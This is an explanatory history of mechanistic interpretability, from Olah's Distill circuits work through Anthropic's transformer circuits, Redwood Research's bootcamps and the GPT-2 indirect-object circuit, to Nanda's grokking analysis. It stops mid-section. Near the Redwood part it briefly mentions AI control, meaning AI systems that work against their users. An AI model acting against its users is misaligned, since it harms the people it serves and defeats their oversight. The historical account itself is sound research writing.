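# How mechanistic interpretability grew from the Distill circuits thread into a field: mentoring, courses and public problem lists

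## The Distill circuits thread and the small group behind it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by working out the computations of its internal parts. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions or even many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers use a training procedure to set the weights, adjusting them slightly over many examples until the outputs are right. Since nobody writes the resulting program by hand, a person can inspect every weight and still not know what method the program uses.

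In 2020, only a few researchers around Chris Olah at OpenAI were looking for such methods in the weights. By 2025, hundreds of people did this work, and many of them had come in through free tutorials, a public list of research problems, a course or a mentor. It is hard to tell whether the teaching caused that growth or only accompanied it.

### Reading an algorithm off the weights

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares studying a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. A compiler turns readable source code into machine instructions. With patience, someone who has only the instructions can still recover what the program does by following the operations, guessing what each stored value stands for, naming it and checking the guess. In a neural network, the weights correspond to the machine instructions, and the neurons correspond roughly to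 the variables that still need names.

A neuron is one small step of the arithmetic. It multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by weights, adds up the products, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Here the a's are the activations (outputs) of the earlier neurons, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Olah's group worked mostly on InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, few enough that a team could imagine going through them one by one.

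Their most thorough case study, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), examines ten of these neurons in an early layer labelled 3b. The neurons respond to curved lines and edges. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation and less as the curve rotates away from it, and together the ten roughly cover the full circle. The network developed these detectors although it was trained only to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds.

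To explain how InceptionV1 detects curves, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced the connections from its curve detectors back to smaller, cruder ones in the previous layer. Each crude detector connects to a full detector through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. When the two detectors share an orientation, the large positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve. At each point on that arc, the full detector adds up evidence that a short piece of curve runs in the right direction. When the crude detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the response. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the full detector, so a person who understands one of the ten full detectors largely understands the rest.

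This mechanism illustrates two of the field's basic concepts. "A curve at this orientation" is a *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents internally. Often a single neuron represents a feature, but in general a feature is a direction, a weighted combination of neurons in a layer. The crude detectors, the full detectors and the weights between them form a *circuit*, a set of connected parts that together perform an identifiable task.

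Because people see patterns easily, the group spent much of its effort checking that it had not imagined this one. They generated images from scratch to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible, and got curves every time. They also drew artificial curves, which pushed a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average activation. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded to them, and his labels matched the strong activations well.

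Strong activations are rare, and many images that activate the neuron weakly contain no obvious curve. When the team weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 percent of that output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible, but the 55 percent figure does not show it. In the synthetic tests, barely visible changes in a curve could move the response by several standard deviations.

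The strongest evidence came from rebuilding the circuit. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues wrote a small program that filled in the weights of an empty network by hand, following their own account of the algorithm. The handmade neurons responded to artificial curves of many sizes and orientations much as the learned ones did. Researchers can fool themselves much more easily with a picture of what a neuron responds to most strongly than with a working copy.

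### Three claims

*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, the series that includes all these articles, on Distill, an online machine learning journal that specialised in interactive diagrams. The essay made three claims about neural networks in general. The first was that features are the basic unit of a network, correspond to directions, and can be understood by people. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, which Olah and colleagues called universality, was that analogous features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. They called all three claims speculative and based the format on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. The first two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third was badly wrong.

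The essay itself describes neurons that complicate its claim about features. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and nobody could find anything that these have in common. Such neurons, called polysemantic, make circuits hard to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them could link any of 25 pairs of meanings.

A car detector provided a clue to the origin of polysemantic neurons. One layer of the network has a clean neuron for cars, with excitatory weights for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this *superposition* and explained it geometrically. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right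 angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, with only a little interference, as long as the overlapping features seldom appear together. Superposition has remained the field's central obstacle, and sparse autoencoders later became popular because they pull overlapping features apart.

The essay offered only anecdotal evidence for universality, as Olah and colleagues acknowledged. Schubert, Voss and colleagues provided better evidence in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021). They studied neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth or blurred texture on the other, which helps detect the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. They found similar families of neurons in three other image networks, always between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the layers. Olah and colleagues had written that finding a feature in an artificial network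 and then in a brain would be very strong evidence for universality, and some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. In 2026 a team that included Andreas Tolias of Stanford reported neurons in the visual cortex of mice that respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026). This seems to be a match, though for a low-level visual feature, where one would expect universality to hold if it holds anywhere.

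### Who wrote the thread, and who joined in

The thread ran from 10 March 2020 to 8 April 2021 and contained nine articles. The research began in 2018, when Olah started trying to explain neurons by their weights.

Distill set the thread up as an open collaboration. Anyone could join a channel on the journal's Slack to propose an article, criticise a published one or ask for a small starter project. The thread's existing authors decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor would settle any disputes. The channel had more than 300 members when *Curve Detectors* came out in 2020 and more than 600 by the end of January 2021.

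Few of them ended up writing anything. Nine people wrote the nine articles, and seven of them worked at OpenAI: Olah, Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov, Shan Carter and Chelsea Voss. The other two, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, are credited on *Visualizing Weights*, for which they wrote a version of the accompanying code in PyTorch, a popular programming framework. Distill had also hoped for critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields, but got little. The clearest example is a comment by two neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, at the end of *Branch Specialization* (2021), by Voss, Goh and colleagues. They found it striking that groups of neurons specialised without any rule requiring it, since many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanism. Besides these four, the acknowledgements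 thank a few dozen people for reading drafts or arguing over them. One of them, Vincent Tjeng, commented on at least seven of the nine articles.

The team welcomed outside contributors, had an audience of hundreds and kept offering small projects, but gained only two outside authors in thirteen months. This was partly because the work was slow. The team had expected to spend a week on the curve family and spent months on it. The work also fit poorly with the rest of machine learning, where researchers mostly want methods that make models better. In *Weight Banding*, the last article of the thread, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) conceded that interpretability had few if any clear successes in improving models, and guessed that more researchers would pay attention if it had them. They also named the small scale of circuits as a major limitation.

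The thread impressed people who worried about the safety of advanced AI. In a forum post, Evan Hubinger praised *Zoom In* for making concrete, testable claims "upon which you might actually be able to build a field". Many later newcomers came from this audience.

### From images to language

In 2021 Olah helped found Anthropic, an AI company started by former OpenAI staff, and continued the research programme there without most of his co-authors. When the new group published its first paper on 22 December 2021, Olah was the only one of the paper's 25 authors who had written for the Distill thread. Carter had joined him at Anthropic by 2024.

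*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) also moved the work from image classifiers to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. It started a new series, the Transformer Circuits thread, on the group's own website. It gave the field its name in print, defining "mechanistic interpretability" as the attempt to reverse-engineer the detailed computations of a transformer, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into source code. In *Zoom In*, the word "mechanistic" occurs only in the notes on who did what. The term is generally credited to Olah, and other researchers have since used it in at least four senses.

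Most of the vocabulary from the image work carried over, but transformers needed two new concepts. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer calculates something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total at each token is called the *residual stream*. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and a layer can use only what the original token and the earlier layers have put there.

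An *attention head* moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. If xᵢ is the residual stream at token i, the head computes

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) )

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The vector W_Q xᵢ is the query of token i, and W_K xⱼ is the key of token j. When the query and key match well, their dot product is large and token i takes much of its information from token j. The softmax turns these products into positive shares that add up to one. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. Much of the paper builds on the observation that where a head attends and what it copies depend on separate matrices, so a researcher can study them separately.

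The group achieved this clarity by severely simplifying the models it studied. They had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. They also had no MLP layers, which contain a transformer's ordinary neurons and about two thirds of its parameters. The group acknowledged that it had made little headway with MLP layers.

### The induction head

The paper's best-known result is a circuit of two heads. When a text runs A B … A, where A and B can be any tokens, the circuit helps the model predict that B comes next, since B followed A last time. In a novel about a family with an unusual surname, for example, the model can complete the name from its first piece after seeing it once.

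At every position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies information about it to the current position. The residual stream at B then contains the information that the current token is B and the previous token was A.

At the final A, the query of the head in the second layer matches keys at positions that come right after an A. The key at B matches because of what the first head wrote, so the second head attends to B. It then copies B's identity into the residual stream at the final A, which raises the model's score for B as the next token. This second head is the *induction head*. In symbols, it attends from position i to position j when tⱼ₋₁ = tᵢ, and then makes tⱼ more likely.

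The circuit needs both layers. Without the first head, the key at B would contain information about B alone, so the second head could not match it to the later A. A one-layer model can also copy earlier tokens, but it has to rely on statistics from training about which tokens tend to follow A. The two-layer circuit uses what followed A earlier in the same text, so it also works on sequences unlike anything in the training data.

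Elhage and colleagues tested this by feeding the model a series of random tokens, repeated three times. Ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help with such input, but the heads still found the earlier copy of the current token and attended to the token after it. The weights were also consistent with this explanation. The matrices that should match identical tokens and those that should copy a token both had the mathematical signature that Elhage and colleagues had proposed for matching and copying.

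The paper reported that large language models also form many induction heads, which made the results from two-layer toy models relevant to larger ones. It proposed that these heads drive much of in-context learning, the ability of a model to get better at predicting a text as it reads more of it. A second paper, in March 2022, concentrated on the "induction bump", a short stretch of training in which this ability appears rather suddenly. A LessWrong post titled *Transformer Circuits* called the analysis of the bump the first detailed circuit-level account of an abrupt change during training. Its author cautioned that it was still an open question how simple induction heads could combine to produce the far more complex behaviour of large models.

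### What a newcomer could do in 2022

The group wanted others to follow, so alongside the first paper it released a playlist of informal videos in which the researchers talk through the theory and their results, including some not yet published. It also released exercises on how networks can implement algorithms in their weights, and a description of Garcon, its internal tool for examining large models.

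The move to language models had set outsiders back, because they could read about the new tools but not use them. InceptionV1 was public, OpenAI's Microscope website displayed its neurons to anyone, and the Distill articles came with code notebooks that readers could run. The new results relied on small attention-only models that Anthropic had trained for the purpose and on software that stayed in the company. The paper carries a correction to a diagram distorted by a bug in the group's own linear-algebra library, an error that an outside reader had little chance of catching. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, was free to download, but even its smallest version has twelve layers and includes the MLP layers that the theory left out.

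Supervision was scarcer still. *Zoom In* had described interpretability as a field without agreed objects of study, methods or standards for judging a result, so a beginner could not learn from a textbook when to believe a finding. Those who knew had mostly learned by working alongside Olah, whom the paper's notes credit with advice and mentorship throughout the project.

Bylines give a rough idea of how many such people there were by mid-2022. The framework paper lists 25 authors and marks six as core contributors to its research or infrastructure: Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda, Catherine Olsson, Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Ben Mann. With Olah that makes seven, the same number as had written the Distill thread from inside OpenAI. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had taken up similar work, and some academics and independent researchers were trying it too. In all, probably a few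 dozen people were reverse-engineering circuits in language models. (A larger number of computational linguists had studied the insides of language models for years, but they mostly called the work something else.) In April 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) still described mechanistic interpretability as a small field, though a quickly growing one.

Mechanistic interpretability could easily have stayed the speciality of one company. Anthropic had the models, the software and most of the experienced people. It also hoped the work would help make its products safe, so it had reason to continue even without outsiders. Several hundred outsiders had already followed the Distill thread with interest, but hardly any had gone on to do the research themselves.

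## Redwood Research's training programmes and the circuit its junior researchers found in GPT-2

Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit, opened in 2021. That year Anthropic's interpretability team let it see their unpublished work on transformers, which gave it a better start than most outsiders had. Late in the year Redwood made interpretability one of its two main lines of research, but it had little experience. Buck Shlegeris, its chief technology officer, had spent three years as a software engineer and two at an older AI safety institute that did quite different work. Redwood recruited mostly people who worried about AI and could program, and many of them still had to learn machine learning.

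### Three weeks of building models from scratch

Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure first ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley from 3 to 22 January 2022. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, and Buck Shlegeris planned for about 20 participants (Habryka and Buck, 2021, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*). According to Buck and Nadeau (2022, *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*), 28 people took part. The second run, in August and September 2022, had room for about 40.

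Applicants filled in a form, took online tests and had an interview. They needed to program well and to know roughly a year's worth of university mathematics, and Redwood strongly favoured people who meant to work on alignment or other causes popular with effective altruists. It paid for travel, housing and food. Neither announcement includes a total cost, but for scale, Redwood's grants up to early 2023 came to just over $21 million, about a third of which went to running a shared office.

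Shlegeris modelled the course on App Academy, a coding school he had attended at 19, and one of that school's founders helped design it. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week. They also had lectures and readings, few of them papers. In the first week they wrote an image classifier from scratch and a simple clone of PyTorch. In the second week they rebuilt two language models, BERT and GPT-2, and loaded the original weights into their own code. The third week covered reinforcement learning and ways to spread training over several processors. Interpretability came up repeatedly, but MLAB was a machine learning course, and some participants were surprised by how little of it dealt with alignment.

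Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first run, although about two thirds of the participants were students who couldn't take a job straight away. In 2023 another AI safety group, ARC Evals (now METR), found that Redwood's programmes and applicant pool had supplied three of its employees and two people on trial, more than any other single source. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt judge MLAB a success. Greenblatt, now one of Redwood's best-known researchers, first came to Redwood to write course material and teach. Shlegeris thinks that perhaps a majority of the participants now work on AI safety, but adds that many would have done so anyway. This is a large caveat because the course mostly selected people who already wanted such jobs.

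The MLAB curriculum stayed in use after Redwood's own courses ended. *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB in Oxford* advertised a two-week version for about ten people, and *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* advertised another version. The ARENA course in London also grew out of MLAB's material.

### "Find the biggest circuit ever"

Redwood's best-known interpretability result came out in November 2022. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, completes a line such as this:

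"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the last clause, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

The first three authors, Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and Arthur Conmy, all worked at Redwood, which had few senior machine learning researchers. The other two were Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt, an assistant professor at Berkeley who advised Redwood part-time. Shlegeris remembers his contribution mainly as telling Wang to look for a bigger circuit than anyone had found. Conmy later mentored newcomers himself.

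They chose the task because it looked easy to interpret. A simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Researchers can also produce thousands of test sentences. The team built theirs from 15 templates, 100 first names and short lists of places and objects.

They measured the model's performance using logits, the raw scores a language model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The *logit difference* is the score for the indirect object (IO, here Mary) minus the score for the subject (S, here John). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of them.

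### Copying activations from one run into another

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Where a head attends hints at what it does, but a head can attend to John without affecting the answer. Researchers have to intervene on the heads to find out which ones change the answer.

The basic method is *activation patching*. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, stores the activations from the second, then reruns the first with one stored activation in place of the original. If the output changes, that part of the model carried information about the difference. Here the second prompt kept the grammar of the first but used three unrelated names, so the drink had no obvious recipient.

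Patching a head also changes everything downstream of it. A drop in the logit difference may mean that the head writes the answer itself, or only that it feeds another head which does. The team therefore developed *path patching*, which measures the effect of one head on one chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head frozen at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the other prompt.
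3. Record what reaches the receiver in this run. The change can have come only from the sender, directly or through MLP layers, because all other heads are frozen.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, give the receiver the recorded input, and let the rest of the model compute as usual.
5. Compare the logit difference with its original value.

The team began with the final output as the receiver and found the few heads that wrote to it directly. They then treated those heads as the receivers and looked for the components that wrote to them.

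### Twenty-six heads

The search ended with 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of John, and the last position is the final "to", where the model must predict the name.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name movers | 3 | At the last position, attend to Mary and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
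| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from John |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At S2, attend back to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Supply the induction heads with what they need |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy names when the usual name movers are missing |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. On average, they put 59 percent of their attention on Mary, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its score. Wang and colleagues also calculated what these heads would write if they attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The negative name movers lower the score of the names they attend to just as consistently. One guess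 is that they help by making the model's predictions less confident, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The S-inhibition heads are more surprising. They attend to the second John and pass on two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where its first mention stands. To separate these, the team patched in outputs from sentences with other names, or with the first two names swapped. The results roughly fit a simple sum:

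logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 when its signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 when the name is random. The model relies more on where John first occurred than on the name itself. With both signals reversed, the logit difference fell to −3.16, and the model predicted John about as strongly as it had predicted Mary when both were intact.

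The position signal comes from the duplicate token heads and the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads in toy models, where they predict what comes next. In this circuit they instead help point to an earlier place in the sentence, though Wang and colleagues didn't work out how.

### The heads that step in

To check whether they had missed any name movers, the researchers removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, although they had expected the model to fail.

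They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads had taken over. They chose an arbitrary cut-off and called the eight heads with the largest effect *backup name movers*. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers. The other four vary, and one of them mostly attends to John.

Backup heads are a problem for the whole method, because a researcher would normally conclude that a part doesn't matter if removing it barely changes the behaviour. Here that conclusion would be wrong. The team suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. That can't be the full explanation, because backup heads have also turned up in GPT-Neo, a similar model trained without dropout.

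### Three tests

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. To apply them, they *knocked out* heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. An earlier version of the study averaged over the IOI sentences themselves, and the companion post *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object* explains why this was a mistake. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the average output still carried the information that some name occurred twice, and knocking out the heads that detect repetition seemed to have almost no effect.

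Write F(C) for the average logit difference when only the circuit C is left intact, and F(M) for that of the whole model M.

*Faithfulness* measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the full model's. The model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance.

*Completeness* asks whether the circuit still matches the model when both lose the same heads. For every set of heads K in the circuit,

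|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Nobody can try every set of 26 heads, so the team sampled. The gap was small when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. When they instead searched for the most damaging set, adding one head after another, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the original logit difference. The circuit failed this test badly, and the researchers could seldom see what the heads in the damaging sets had in common.

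To test *minimality*, the team checked whether every head was needed. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal made its contribution visible. All 26 passed, but the threshold was low, and some heads changed the result by only about 1 percent of the original logit difference.

A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why faithfulness alone is a poor guide. The simpler circuit had half the heads and no backups, yet it was more faithful, with a gap to the full model of only 0.1. It did much worse than the larger circuit when the team removed heads at random or by class, and both did about equally badly under the targeted search.

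The explanation suggested a way to fool the model. If the circuit works by discarding repeated names, repeating Mary should cause errors. When the team inserted a short sentence about Mary having a good day, GPT-2 wrongly rated John as more likely than Mary 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. One author came up with these examples in about an hour, though they conceded that someone could have found them without knowing about the circuit.

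### How the explanation has held up

Neel Nanda, who had worked on the Anthropic papers, went through the study with its three junior authors in the video *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*. He called it perhaps the third example of a well-understood circuit in a real model. ICLR 2023 accepted the paper, but the programme chairs asked for a more critical discussion of limitations and for changes to claims that went beyond the evidence. A reviewer also objected to averaging logit differences, because a circuit can produce differences that are far too high on some sentences and far too low on others and still look faithful on average.

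Redwood developed a harsher test, *causal scrubbing*, in 2022. It starts from a precise hypothesis about which information each part of a model uses, then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap shouldn't matter. If the hypothesis is right, the model's performance holds up. In a comment on *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, one of the paper's authors reported that the circuit kept about 50 percent of the logit difference under a lenient version of the test and 22 percent under a stricter one. In both cases the results varied so much between sentences that the standard deviation exceeded the average.

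Averages had also hidden failures on particular names. For *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024), written during a MATS fellowship, a researcher ran the model on all 9 million sentences that fit one half of the original templates. GPT-2 failed for a noticeable share of the names, and with "Lisa" it didn't do the task at all. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 percent, probably because it uses a stricter measure than the original paper. The original figure of 99.3 percent counts how often the model rates the correct name as more likely than the other name in the sentence, and ignores every other word the model might choose.

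Other researchers tested how far the circuit generalises by trying prompts on which the three-step procedure should fail, including some that repeat both names. They found that the model reused all the heads in the circuit and added only a few connections. The list of heads therefore seems more reliable than the description of what they compute.

The circuit is now so well known that it is hard to use for testing AI agents that do interpretability research. An agent that appears to rediscover it may only be recalling it from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 lists the main classes of heads and some of their exact locations, but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

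### REMIX

In October 2022 Redwood invited applications for a research sprint to train people on the same kind of problem as the study. Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) describe the sprint in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*. Redwood expected to take 30 to 50 people, most of them for at least a month in December or January. It paid them for their time and covered travel and housing. Applicants took programming tests and had an interview. They needed some PyTorch and linear algebra but no background in interpretability, and experience of experiments in any science counted in their favour.

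The first week was a course in which participants learned to examine a model's internals with Redwood's software, reproduced earlier findings on induction heads and practised causal scrubbing. On the Friday they replicated part of the IOI result. They then worked in small groups under Redwood's direction, and each group tried to explain a behaviour of a language model, usually GPT-2 small. Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for any serious finding because it needed a common standard for checking dozens of beginners' work.

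Shlegeris had doubts about this kind of research before the programme started. In the announcement he called it "streetlight interpretability", after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He suspected that clean algorithms like the one for IOI were exceptions and that language models mostly rely on huge numbers of small correlations. He also thought it plausible that such case studies would become less useful after another ten or so.

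Few papers came out of REMIX. The most likely example is a 2023 study by Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Variengien on how GPT-2 small handles "greater than". Given a sentence about a war that began in 1732 and ended in "17–", the model gives higher probability to two-digit endings above 32. The researchers used path patching to find the heads and MLP layers responsible. The study shares its method, its model and Variengien with the IOI project, so a link with REMIX is probable but unconfirmed. Critics of Redwood reported in March 2023 that many REMIX projects had failed for lack of experienced supervision.

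### Why Redwood left

Redwood was losing faith in mechanistic interpretability while it was still teaching participants how to do it. During a week's break in the programme, around December 2022, Shlegeris asked himself whether the research really made sense, and he grew less convinced as he thought about it. Greenblatt says they had already grown much more pessimistic before REMIX began.

One reason was causal scrubbing, which Redwood used to score how good an explanation was. When the staff applied it to published explanations, including their own, the scores were poor. Greenblatt came to feel that the literature had implied a much deeper understanding than anyone actually had.

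His own unpublished work suggested the same thing. He asked how small language models, with two to four layers, decide between "is" and "was", rather than choosing a task that looked easy. Both words are so common that predicting them correctly matters a lot to a model's performance. He read an enormous amount of web text and found many small rules, with corrections to the rules and further corrections to those. He saw no simple way to write them all down. He argues that researchers who report one mechanism often neglect to ask how much of the behaviour it accounts for.

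The staff also tried to name safety problems that would require this kind of understanding, but nearly every one they thought of seemed to have an easier solution. In 2023 they looked for problems where access to a model's internals would work better than simpler methods, and often found that the simpler methods did better. Later that year they turned to AI control, which studies how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its users.

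Shlegeris now says of Redwood's work, "What we should have done is not do interpretability, basically." He thinks he chose the field partly because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, which turned out not to be the skill it needed most. If Redwood was going to do interpretability at all, he wishes its researchers had worked like the first people with a microscope, looking at many things, measuring them simply and reporting what they saw. Greenblatt blames much of the failure on the team's inexperience and its sticking with methods too long.

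They are less critical of the IOI paper. Shlegeris believes it helped the field, if only by showing that in some cases things won't "work as nicely as you'd want". He still thinks interpretability research is worth doing, though no longer for the reasons Redwood took it up.

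## A first project on a small model: how a network learned modular addition

While Redwood's researchers were studying how GPT-2 handles names, Neel Nanda was reverse-engineering a much smaller network that could only do modular addition. He had left Anthropic a few months earlier, as he mentions in his blog note *Interlude*, and he started the project on holiday because the puzzle bothered him. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) appeared on 15 August 2022 as a forum post with a code notebook. In January 2023 it became a paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023).

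The network does modular addition. It adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12 in place of 113, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

### Memorising first, generalising later

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda trained the network on 30 percent of them and kept the rest for testing. It soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the others, so it had memorised the answers. Training would normally stop there, but if it continues, accuracy on the unseen questions rises sharply to nearly 100 percent after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). This late jump is called *grokking*. Researchers at OpenAI had reported it earlier in 2022, but nobody knew why it happened.

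The network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It had roughly 225,000 weights, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda found that the network turns numbers into angles. Pick a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The number a then corresponds to the angle wa on a circle. To add two numbers, rotate by one angle and then by the other. Since a full turn leads back to the start, the remainder takes care of itself. The network works in four steps:

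1. It converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, it computes a score, which is largest when c is the right answer:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

4. It repeats this for a few frequencies and adds up the scores.

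A modulus of 7 is small enough to try by hand. Take 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 after removing 7. With k = 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the number 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. Step 2 gives

cos(w(5+4)) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sin(w(5+4)) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

which is exactly where the number 2 sits on the circle. Step 3 then produces these scores:

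| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, come fairly close. Other frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores puts the right answer far ahead. Using several frequencies matters much more with a modulus of 113, where a single frequency gives the runner-up 0.998 and the right answer 1. The network Nanda studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Networks from other training runs use different ones.

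Most of this is easy for a neural network. The first step is a lookup table with 113 entries, and the last two only multiply by fixed weights and add. The difficulty is in step 2, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Attention can do that, since it multiplies what a head copies by how much it attends. To Nanda's surprise, the neurons did it too. In an endnote to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* he gives the approximation

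max(0, 0.5 + cos x + cos y) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos x + 0.695 cos y + 0.43 cos x cos y

whose last term is the product the network needs.

Nanda had not expected any of this. He read the algorithm off the weights after noticing, with Lieberum, that nearly everything inside the network rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed. (A friend of his came up with the same algorithm independently.)

### Checking the explanation

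Periodic patterns could be a by-product of something else, so Nanda and colleagues looked for further evidence. They examined the matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 possible answers. It could have used over a hundred independent directions, but it used about ten, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Most neurons also specialised in a single frequency. For 433 of them, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of that frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in their activity.

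They then interfered with the network and watched its loss, the error measure that training minimises. The original loss was very low, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

- When they replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3 percent.
- When they removed all frequencies from the output except the five, the loss fell by 70 percent.
- When they erased the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27. Guessing at random would give about 4.73.

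I think most readers would find the second result the most convincing, because the network improved when researchers deleted everything outside their explanation, so it can't have been relying on the deleted parts. Some details remained unexplained, such as why the first layer encodes a sixth frequency that the neurons don't use.

### What happened before the jump

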